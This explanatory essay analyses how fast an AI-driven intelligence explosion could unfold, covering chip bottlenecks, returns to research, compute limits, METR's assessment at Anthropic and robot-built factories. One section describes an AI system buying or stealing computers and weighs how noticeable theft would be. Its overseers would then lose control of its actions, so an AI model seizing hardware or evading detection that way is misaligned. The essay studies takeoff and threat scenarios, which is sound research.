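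Chalmers also considers what would happen if speed and intelligence increased together. Suppose each generation can build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent in two years of experienced time. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four calendar years, but speed would grow much faster than intelligence. The tenth successor, which arrives a day and a half before the end, is 1,024 times as fast as the original and only 2.6 times as intelligent, if a number can measure that. By the time the machines were 1,000 times as intelligent, their speed would have doubled 73 times, a factor of about 10^22. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinities, but he thinks both speed and intelligence could go far beyond the human level, since human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits.

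Hutter points out that if faster chips sped up a virtual society and its surroundings equally, the inhabitants would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. If the extra computing power went into more inhabitants instead, no individual would think any better, although the larger society might invent things sooner. A thinker that sped up while its surroundings did not would have more time to consider each observation, but Hutter suspects that there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. A chip researcher is in this position, because many of the observations are test results from silicon wafers, which take just as long to process however fast the researcher thinks.

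### How much of the work is thinking?

*Sustained Strong Recursion* uses a thought experiment to estimate how strong the loop already is. In it, Intel's engineers must use either ten-year-old computers or computers from ten years in the future, delivered in sealed boxes. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time for chips would be 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the future ones, instead of 18. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, hardware from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast.

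A reader called Jed, who had worked at Intel, told Yudkowsky that he had underestimated the effect of computers on chip design. Engineers have to find the slowest signal paths on a chip and check every fix in a physical simulation, and more computing power lets them simulate more accurately and leave smaller safety margins. Jed guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, a design cycle would run hundreds of times as fast. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known the work relied so heavily on simulation. But Jed assumed no gain in developing the manufacturing process, which determines how many transistors fit on a chip, because much of that work consists of physical experiments.

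Better design can make chips much faster without a better manufacturing process. In 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained how a single Nvidia chip had become a thousand times faster at running AI models over ten years. Simpler number formats contributed a factor of 16, more complex instructions 12.5, skipping unnecessary zeros 2, and better manufacturing only 2.5. Existing factories could make chips with many improvements of the first three kinds, but some of these can't continue for long. For example, number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 and then 4, and they can't go below 1.

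AI already does some of this design work. Google has used an AI system, AlphaChip, to lay out parts of several generations of its own AI chips. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that another system, AlphaEvolve, had found unnecessary bits in a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit, and that Google would include the simpler version in a future chip. That year two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence to build a loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips run better AI. Signal Hub's *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing* (April 2026), an industry digest, reported that AI systems had designed a real processor from start to finish. A complete design is still some way from a chip that can compete with Nvidia's. Signal Hub's May 2026 issue described human chip designers as the industry's scarcest resource, so automating their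 work should ease a shortage.

Another explanation of Moore's law gives thinking a smaller role. According to Wright's law, costs fall by a steady percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles, because manufacturers learn from making things. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that this predicts exponentially falling costs if production grows exponentially, as chip production has. If each doubling of cumulative output cut costs by 20%, halving the cost would require cumulative output to grow more than eightfold. If this explanation is right, faster researchers would make little difference unless factories also produced many more chips. The historical data can't easily separate the two explanations, because research and production grew together.

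### How fast the industry moves now

The computing power that a dollar buys in leading AI chips has been growing by roughly 30 to 40% a year, doubling every two to three years. Total AI computing power has grown much faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that it had been rising about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Better value for money accounts for only about a quarter of those doublings, and higher spending accounts for most of the rest.

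Spending can't keep rising at that pace for long. The four largest North American cloud providers are spending roughly $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power*. If that sum grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate implied by the figures above, it would exceed the present size of the American economy in a little over four years. To keep computing power growing at its current rate after that, the industry would have to improve its chips or cut their cost much faster than it does today.

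Expanding chip production is slow. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States, describes the delays. A leading-edge chip factory, or fab, costs $10 billion to $25 billion and contains hundreds or thousands of specialised machines. The most advanced fabs need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them, and it sold 44 in 2024. The first five waits in the table come from the engineer, and the last from the Virginia utility Dominion Energy in 2024.

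| Step | Typical wait |
| --- | --- |
| Turning a bare silicon wafer into finished chips | Up to several months |
| Assembling an EUV machine and setting it up in a fab | 7 to 9 months |
| Receiving an EUV machine after ordering it | 12 to 18 months |
| Getting a new process to produce enough working chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a fab | About 18 months in Taiwan, 38 in the United States |
| Connecting a very large data centre to the grid in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |

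Some of these waits overlap, since a company can order machines while it builds the fab. Memory chips have also become a bottleneck, and new memory factories are no quicker to build. Micron broke ground on one in Idaho in September 2022, and at the end of 2025 it expected the first wafers in mid-2027.

A determined company can avoid some of the delays. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days, and brought in gas turbines rather than wait for a full grid connection. This showed how quickly a company can put finished chips to use, but xAI didn't make any new ones.

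### Could AI make chip factories grow faster?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that sceptics of an intelligence explosion often focus on hardware. The Samsung engineer makes their case in detail, imagining AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, starting tomorrow. The industry expects advanced chipmaking capacity to grow by 14% a year. The engineer thinks such AI would raise this to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two or three years, which would shorten the doubling time from 5.3 years to a little over four.

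The argument is that the slow work is physical rather than office work. Making a chip takes thousands of steps that interact in ways nobody fully understands, and a small change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Some defects appear only when a factory is processing a thousand wafers a day. AI could find the cause of a defect much sooner, but only after the factory had produced the defective wafers. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and manufacturers have to run new machines for weeks or months to discover which parts fail with age. Better planning might save three to six months when building a fab. The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little, because leading fabs already run automatically apart from maintenance and repairs.

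The engineer's account of how a fab works is useful, but the growth figures are much less certain, and the engineer calls them a guess. The 14% baseline depends on how much companies choose to invest, and they have usually been careful because a glut of chips can ruin them. If each new chip could do the work of several well-paid people, they would order far more machines, and ASML's suppliers would have good reason to expand. The figures also measure manufacturing capacity rather than computing power, which has grown far faster because designs improved and manufacturers gave AI chips a larger share of their advanced production. If AI chips used a tenth of that production, for instance, giving them all of it would increase their output tenfold without any new fabs. After that, growth would depend on new capacity and better designs. The engineer also considers AI that works ten times as fast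 as people, which is much less than a superintelligence, and would change their mind if AI found a way to predict defects without test wafers, helped ASML triple its output within two years, or invented a kind of lithography that didn't need EUV machines.

### Would a shortage of chips hold back everything else?

Robots and automated offices would need chips too, so slow chip production might limit the growth of the whole economy. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double in about a year using present production methods. Several readers questioned this in the comments. One had expected advanced chip production to be the main obstacle and thought it would be difficult to double it every year with current technology.

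Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary equipment to hold the rest back, and that an economy could compensate for long waits by building a larger chip industry in advance. The reader wasn't convinced that money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly, and suggested that the shortage might appear at the fourth doubling of the economy rather than the first. By then the economy would need about 16 times as many chips.

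The size of the chip industry in Binder's model depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker. He assumes that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces 130 workers. If those workers are each paid $70,000 a year, together they earn $425,000 in 17 days. On this assumption, about 10 million H100s could do the thinking of the entire American workforce, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock already exceeded that number at the end of 2025.

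The figure of 130 comes from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who concluded in 2020 that about 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain. He gave a plausible range from a hundred times less to a hundred times more. At the top of that range, one server would replace only 1.3 workers and cost as much as they earn in nearly five years. Replacing the American workforce would then take about a billion H100s, and chips would be one of the economy's most important products. Today's AI systems don't show where in the range the true figure lies, because they need very little computing power for some tasks and still can't do others at all.

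EUV machines might be hard to multiply, but older kinds of chip can be made without them. One example is Nvidia's A100, released in 2020 and manufactured by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's leading chips. It does about a third as much arithmetic per second as an H100, and a little more than half as much per watt. An economy that couldn't get enough EUV machines could therefore keep growing on older technology, although it would need several times as many chips and nearly twice as much electricity for the same work.

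Much of this disagreement is about timing. Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow once it had reorganised itself for growth, while the Samsung engineer looks at the next two or three years. Chip production could plausibly grow slowly at first, then quickly once AI systems and robots had built more factories for the machines that fabs need. The early delay matters most for a superintelligence that improves within months, because few new fabs would be ready in time.

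### Spreading onto chips that already exist

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* concludes that if takeoff is fast, the location of the important chips is already settled. Yudkowsky's rapid takeoff scenario also starts with chips that people have already built. The AI system rewrites its software, or buys or steals access to far more computers, and needs no new chip factory until those gains run out.

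Copying software is quick. Solomonoff noted in 1985 that training one intelligent machine would be expensive but training the next would be cheap, because the contents of one machine's memory can be transferred to another. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 13 minutes. Holding the copy in memory would then take at least 13 H100s, and running it would take more, because the chips also need memory for the computation.

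The easiest chips to obtain are those the system's developer already controls. Companies divide their chips between training new models, research and serving customers, and they could move many of them to a promising system within days. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 200 billion operations, and an H100 achieves 30% of its theoretical speed. Then 100,000 H100s running the model would generate about 150 million tokens a second, as many as 50 million people talking at once. Each copy of the model would still run at ordinary AI speed, so the extra chips would help most with work that can be split into parts.

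A system could also rent chips. At the price Binder uses, $2.50 an hour for each H100, renting 100,000 of them for a year would cost $2.2 billion. Large companies can afford this, and an AI system that earned its own money might eventually afford it too. But cloud companies would have to take most of those chips from other customers, and renting so many would be hard to hide.

Yudkowsky thought a system might also steal poorly defended computers, if its goals allowed it. Home computers, however, would run a large model slowly. If a terabyte model were spread over 100 of them, each with 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, every token would have to pass through all 100 machines in turn. At 30 milliseconds per transfer over the internet, the model would produce one token every three seconds, about a tenth as fast as a person talks. Running many conversations at once would raise the total output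 but not the speed of any one of them. Smaller models that fit on a single home computer would avoid this delay. To run a large model quickly, the system would need to steal machines in a data centre, where the owners are more likely to notice.

The number of existing chips is limited. If a system started with 5% of the world's AI computing power and acquired all the rest, it would have 20 times as much as it started with, or a little over four doublings. At the recent pace, the chip industry takes about two and a half years to deliver that much growth. A system could achieve it in weeks by taking over existing hardware, but only once.

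Yudkowsky also thought that extra hardware might start a feedback loop that was too weak before, because better algorithms are more useful on a large computer than on a small one. Similarly, spending a million dollars to make a business 1% more efficient is a terrible investment for a company worth $10 million but a very good one for a company worth $1 billion. An AI design that could barely improve itself might therefore begin to improve rapidly with a hundred thousand times as much computing power, much as a nuclear pile can become self-sustaining when more uranium is added. He said he saw very little way to estimate how likely this was.

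## Can better software speed it up without new hardware?

A system that can't get more chips can still grow by using the ones it has more efficiently. Better software lets the same data centre run more copies, or train a better model on the same budget. If AI systems develop that software, either gain means more or better researchers working on the next improvement. This loop could produce a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms alone, without more chips. This is the most plausible way for a takeoff to happen within months, because it doesn't have to wait for a chip factory or a power station.

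### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Better software adds researchers, but finding it uses up the easier ideas. The returns to research, written r, capture the balance between the two effects: r is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If A is software efficiency and E is all the research done so far, then A is proportional to E^r. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The amount they do each year is then proportional to A, so

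dE/dt = k × E^r

Ord starts from this growth equation, in which r is the exponent. Growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1 and exponential if r is exactly 1. If r is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

To double efficiency, the researchers have to multiply total past research by 2^(1/r). At r = 1.2, each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before, but with twice as many researchers it takes about 11% less time. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work, so even with twice as many researchers it takes about 35% more time. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

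| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time to become 1,024 times as efficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 35% more | 27 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 11% less | 3 years 2 months |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 29% less | 1 year 8 months |

An r slightly above 1 is therefore not enough for a sudden explosion. The starting speed also matters a great deal. If a company replaced a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI ones, the first doubling might take weeks instead of months, and all the times in the last column would shrink in proportion.

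The table also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, but in practice they duplicate some of each other's efforts. If doubling their number raised their output by only 41%, the threshold for r would still be 1, as long as the estimate of r allowed for the duplication. At r = 1.2, though, each software doubling would take only 6% less time than the last.

### More researchers or better ones

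This equation treats a better researcher as equivalent to some number of worse ones. Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their tasks almost instantly, but people still have to do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks, leaving less computing power for each. Capability and efficiency each have their own returns to research, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above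 1.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The capability figure relies on data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models by measuring the length of task they can complete half the time. For the leading models, that length has doubled every four to seven months. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, 49% of the simulations produced an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, so the usual question about r, which concerns efficiency, is still the right one to ask first.

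### Is r above 1?

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's researchers did this for several kinds of software in 2024 and got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records of research effort, and about 1.4 for image recognition. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the research organisation Forethought used a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

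*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* bases its estimate of r on leading AI companies. It has efficiency tripling each year, research computing power growing 3.7-fold and research staff growing 2.3-fold. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, total effort grows about 3.2-fold a year and r is 0.96.

All these estimates are so close to 1 that a modest error in either growth rate could change the answer, and measurements of algorithmic progress differ by much more than that. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated roughly threefold a year for language models, but in *A Rosetta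 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and another group of co-authors put it at about sixfold.

The sixfold estimate uses a statistical method from educational testing, described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The method places models and benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks and estimate how much less computing power a newer model needed to reach a given score. If research effort grows 3.2-fold a year, progress of 2.5-fold a year implies an r of 0.8, and sixfold progress implies 1.6. In Tadepalli's simulations, no explosion occurred when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, but one occurred 85% of the time when it was in the fastest fifth.

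There is some reason to favour the higher figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates have typically been too high. Outsiders who overestimate the computing power used to train a model will underestimate how much its software contributed. Estimates like the GPT-2 one also miss some progress because they rely on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on the later stage, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

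Much of the past progress in software may have required a growing stock of chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations one by one in small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing power used. If the stock of chips stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop growing too. Companies also improve their models by buying better data, and past estimates may have credited those gains to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes experiments to separate these effects, such as giving groups of researchers randomly chosen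 computing budgets and comparing their progress.

### Thorstad and Felten on diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who predict an intelligence explosion need far more evidence than they have given, because they expect very fast growth to continue for a long time. One of his main reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find, for which he cites Bloom and colleagues' figures on the research effort behind Moore's law.

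Diminishing returns of this kind are already part of r, and the chip example is a poor one for Thorstad's case. An 18-fold rise in effort over about 21 doublings implies an r of around 5, far above the threshold. The same study's estimates for the American economy as a whole would support him better, since they imply an r of about 0.3. Ideas have become harder to find in both cases, but at very different rates, and nobody knows which case AI software will resemble.

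His demand for sustained growth is harder to answer. Even if r is above 1 today, it must eventually fall, because no algorithm can do useful work with no computation. People disagree about how far away that limit is. A person learns to speak fluently after hearing perhaps a few hundred million words, while leading language models train on more than ten trillion. This suggests there may be a lot of room for improvement, although evolution gave the human brain a head start that the word count doesn't include.

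Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a related argument in a series of blog posts in 2018. He argued that self-improvement doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may contribute less than the one before. He pointed to computer chess, where the ratings of the best programs had risen in roughly a straight line for decades while the computers running them became exponentially faster. If exponentially growing inputs produce only steady gains in intelligence, a machine that uses its gains to improve its own design may never improve at a faster rate.

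However, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. In the chess rating system, every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds. Neither scale measures how much better a program would be at designing its successor, which is what matters here.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built with the Rosetta Stone method, raises the productivity of AI research. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if one point makes research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on what AI companies' engineers report about how much AI helps them. By that estimate, progress could not yet sustain its own acceleration in September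 2026, but the gain per point had been rising. The estimate is rough because engineers can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million AIs that replaced these researchers would have less computing power for experiments than the people had, because the AIs also need chips to run on.

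How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and computing power. Economists often use a formula in which that elasticity is constant. If C is computing power for experiments, L is labour, both start at 1, and each has an equal share, then

research output = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With C fixed at 1, output therefore cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). Unlimited labour raises output at most twofold when σ is 0.5, and at most 32-fold when σ is about 0.83.

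| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

Epoch AI's researchers used this reasoning to argue that a software explosion might soon end. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, but suggested looking at the rest of the economy. Economists had estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7, which would limit the gain to fivefold.

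Manufacturing may be a bad guide to research, because a researcher with too few chips can think harder about which experiment to run, while an assembly-line worker can't do much without the line. The limit on research speed is also very sensitive to the elasticity. Raising the elasticity from 0.7 to 0.83 raises the limit from 5 to 32 times the normal speed, at which researchers would get through ten years of work in less than four months. Progress could therefore be very dramatic before research reaches its limit, though once research speed stops rising, harder ideas would start to slow progress again.

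Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first serious attempt to measure the elasticity at AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that when computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, companies will switch heavily towards it only if it is a good substitute for staff. They first estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible. When they instead measured computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

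The estimates differ because a unit of computing power became much cheaper, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose even faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing rather than staff. If computing is counted in operations, they were shifting towards an input that was getting cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labour. If it is counted in near-frontier experiments, the same shift happened despite the rising price, which suggests that companies couldn't do without it.

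Neither result should settle the matter. Both rest on 27 data points, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

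If the elasticity is exactly 1, research speed has no fixed limit, but extra labour still counts only in proportion to its share. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives labour a share of one-third, so the r of 0.96 falls to 0.32 once computing power stops growing. An explosion would then need an r above 3 by the usual measure. Tadepalli's 49% figure doesn't allow for this effect, because his model counts the chips that run AI researchers but not the ones they need for experiments.

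Progress without new hardware depends a lot on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a full training run predicts the result well enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power of one full run. Better software also lets the same chips train more models of a given ability. AI systems that became better at extrapolating from small models would get more useful experiments out of those chips. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as the best human experts, which is direct evidence that good judgment can replace some computing power. But all their experiments ran on a single chip, and some problems appear only in very large models.

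Training time is another obstacle, since each new generation of models could take months to train. Forethought counts this as one of the two main reasons an explosion might fail, but concludes that there are plausible ways around both. A company whose software has become twice as efficient could train an equally capable model in half the time, or a better one in the same time. Training new generations more often means accepting a smaller improvement in each.

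After allowing for such obstacles, Forethought concluded that the first AI systems able to automate AI research could easily make overall AI progress more than three times as fast, averaged over a year, and perhaps more than ten times as fast. It ruled out a thirtyfold speed-up without a major change in how people build AI. The simulations hold computing power constant and treat half of recent AI progress as coming from software, so software has to make six years' worth of progress in one year to produce three years' worth of overall progress. Even a tenfold speed-up is much slower than a takeoff in days, but it would fit more progress into one year than separates GPT-2 from the models of 2026.

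### When weak loops add up

Advances in the rest of the economy might also speed up software progress. In May 2026 Davidson and other co-authors published a model in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and extra output pays for more investment. If AI fully automates software research and also automates just 5% of the work elsewhere, the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that its equations give infinite values.

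In models of this type, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its links, and the strengths of separate loops add together. This is why 5% can matter so much. As a simplified example, suppose r is 0.8 for software, so the software loop would die out by itself. For chips, the historical record implies an r of about 5. If AI does 5% of chip research, the chip loop adds 5% of 5, or 0.25. The total is 1.05, which is enough for an explosion.

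That result holds only if the work left to people doesn't hold up the work AI does. The example assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two. If the elasticity were 0.5, even unlimited AI labour on 5% of the tasks would raise chip researchers' output by only about 5%, and the chip loop would add almost nothing in the long run. The wider economy has many tasks that people can't easily replace or do without, so the lower value is quite possible.

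The May 2026 result also assumes that software research is fully automated, while Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation and instead estimates how quickly the remaining human share shrinks. Like similar growth models, it assumes that past rates of diminishing returns will still apply in a period when research would be moving far faster than it ever has. If a chip factory takes three years to build, the six-year date leaves only enough time to finish one and use it to help build a second.

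### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Until 2026, almost all the evidence about this loop came from outside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much better information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

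METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

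METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

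A doubling of speed doesn't show that r is above 1. If AI tools made researchers twice as productive and then stopped improving, progress would double in speed and later slow down as ideas became harder to find. To tell this apart from the start of an explosion, we'd need to know how quickly software efficiency was improving and how much research effort each improvement took. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic removed them from the public version.

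Anthropic also withheld other intermediate measurements, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the company said it did so to avoid helping other developers go faster. That reason is believable, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help competitors, but outsiders still can't check the conclusion. Anthropic also dropped a planned review of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

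Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

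Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the assessment as a sign that AI research might be less than a year from running itself. He noted that METR had found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration. He also noted that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Many informed people had underestimated the pace, but a projection from one year of acceleration assumes that the feedback loop keeps getting stronger. The analysis of bottlenecks that might support this assumption is among the parts Anthropic redacted.

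In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated from this that coding agents must have made researchers more than twice as productive, if each line was as useful as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and that condition is hard to meet because AI systems can easily produce long-winded code. Even a researcher who is twice as productive may have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

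AI is still weakest at the parts of research that are hard to score. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training works best when a computer can check the answer, which it rarely can for a choice of research direction. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider the possibility that AI will become extremely good at optimising a training program while improving much less at other work, including the search for new kinds of algorithm.

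## How fast could automated factories build more factories?

Better algorithms can get more out of existing chips, but they can't add power stations or steel mills. Physical industry grows slowly today partly because workers can't be manufactured. A company can double the machines in a factory within a year or two, but extra machines produce little without extra people to run them. In a standard economic model where a third of income goes to the owners of machines and the rest to workers, doubling the machines alone raises output by 26%, while doubling both machines and workers raises it by 100%.

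If robots could do all the work, factories could make their own workers. Output could go into more machines and robots, which would produce still more output. The United States now consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, attributes this mainly to the fixed workforce, since there is little point in building a factory that nobody can staff.

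This loop can run without new discoveries, because a robot factory can grow by building a second factory just like the first. Software research, by contrast, slows as the easy ideas run out. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. New discoveries could still make the loop accelerate. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that if a larger economy also innovates more, doubling its machines and workers more than doubles its output, so each round of growth is faster than the last. The paper presents this as strong but not conclusive evidence that growth would accelerate, because other bottlenecks may also be holding growth down today.

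### How soon would a robot pay for itself?

Suppose a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to build and does work that an employer would pay a person $30 an hour to do. If it works day and night, it does about $260,000 of work a year and repays its cost in about six weeks.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses $30,000 as its central price for a humanoid robot because the robot needs much the same parts as a car, such as motors, metal and electronics. But this is a guess at the price under mass production, and full-size humanoids still cost far more because companies build them in small numbers. At $100,000, the payback time is 20 weeks. If the robot also worked at half human speed and spent half its time charging or under repair, the payback time would be about a year and a half, and many companies would still buy it.

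The payback time differs from the time robots would take to double in number. The price of a robot depends on there already being a robot factory, and mines, steelworks and power stations that can supply it. Once demand exceeded their capacity, the robots would have to build more of these as well as more robots. The $30 wage would also fall as robots became common.

### From AI managers to robot factories

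Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to estimate the whole process in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They expect it to begin with AI systems directing human workers. Some systems would use cameras and microphones to follow each job and advise the worker as it happened, while others reorganised whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers would become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as office workers lost their jobs. Together these gains would raise physical output about tenfold, which they think could happen within a few years.

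A tenfold increase in output looks too high. Better instructions for its operators wouldn't let a blast furnace make ten times as much steel, and twice as many workers would need more machines. The threefold gain for firms comes from the gap between average firms and very productive ones, but part of that gap reflects better locations, higher prices and measurement errors, which AI advice couldn't change. After allowing for this using American data, Binder estimated that frontier-quality management would increase what a typical factory produces from the same inputs by only a little over 10%.

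After that, robots would take over the physical work. No single robot would have to copy itself. Machines in many different factories would make parts for one another, and together they could reproduce the whole system. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways:

- American manufacturing produces about half as much value each year as its buildings and equipment are worth, so it would take about two years to reproduce them. Running day and night under better management could shorten this to a year or less.
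- A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year repays its price in five months. But if a factory's cost is normally spread over ten years of production, a robot population that doubles every year has to cover that cost in one, which makes the factory's share of each robot's price ten times as large. After adjusting for this and for cheaper AI office work, they again get about a year or less.

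The estimate is about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix, so it is rough. The last doubling of the world's industrial robots took six years. In a final stage, called molecular manufacturing, much smaller machines might copy themselves much faster.

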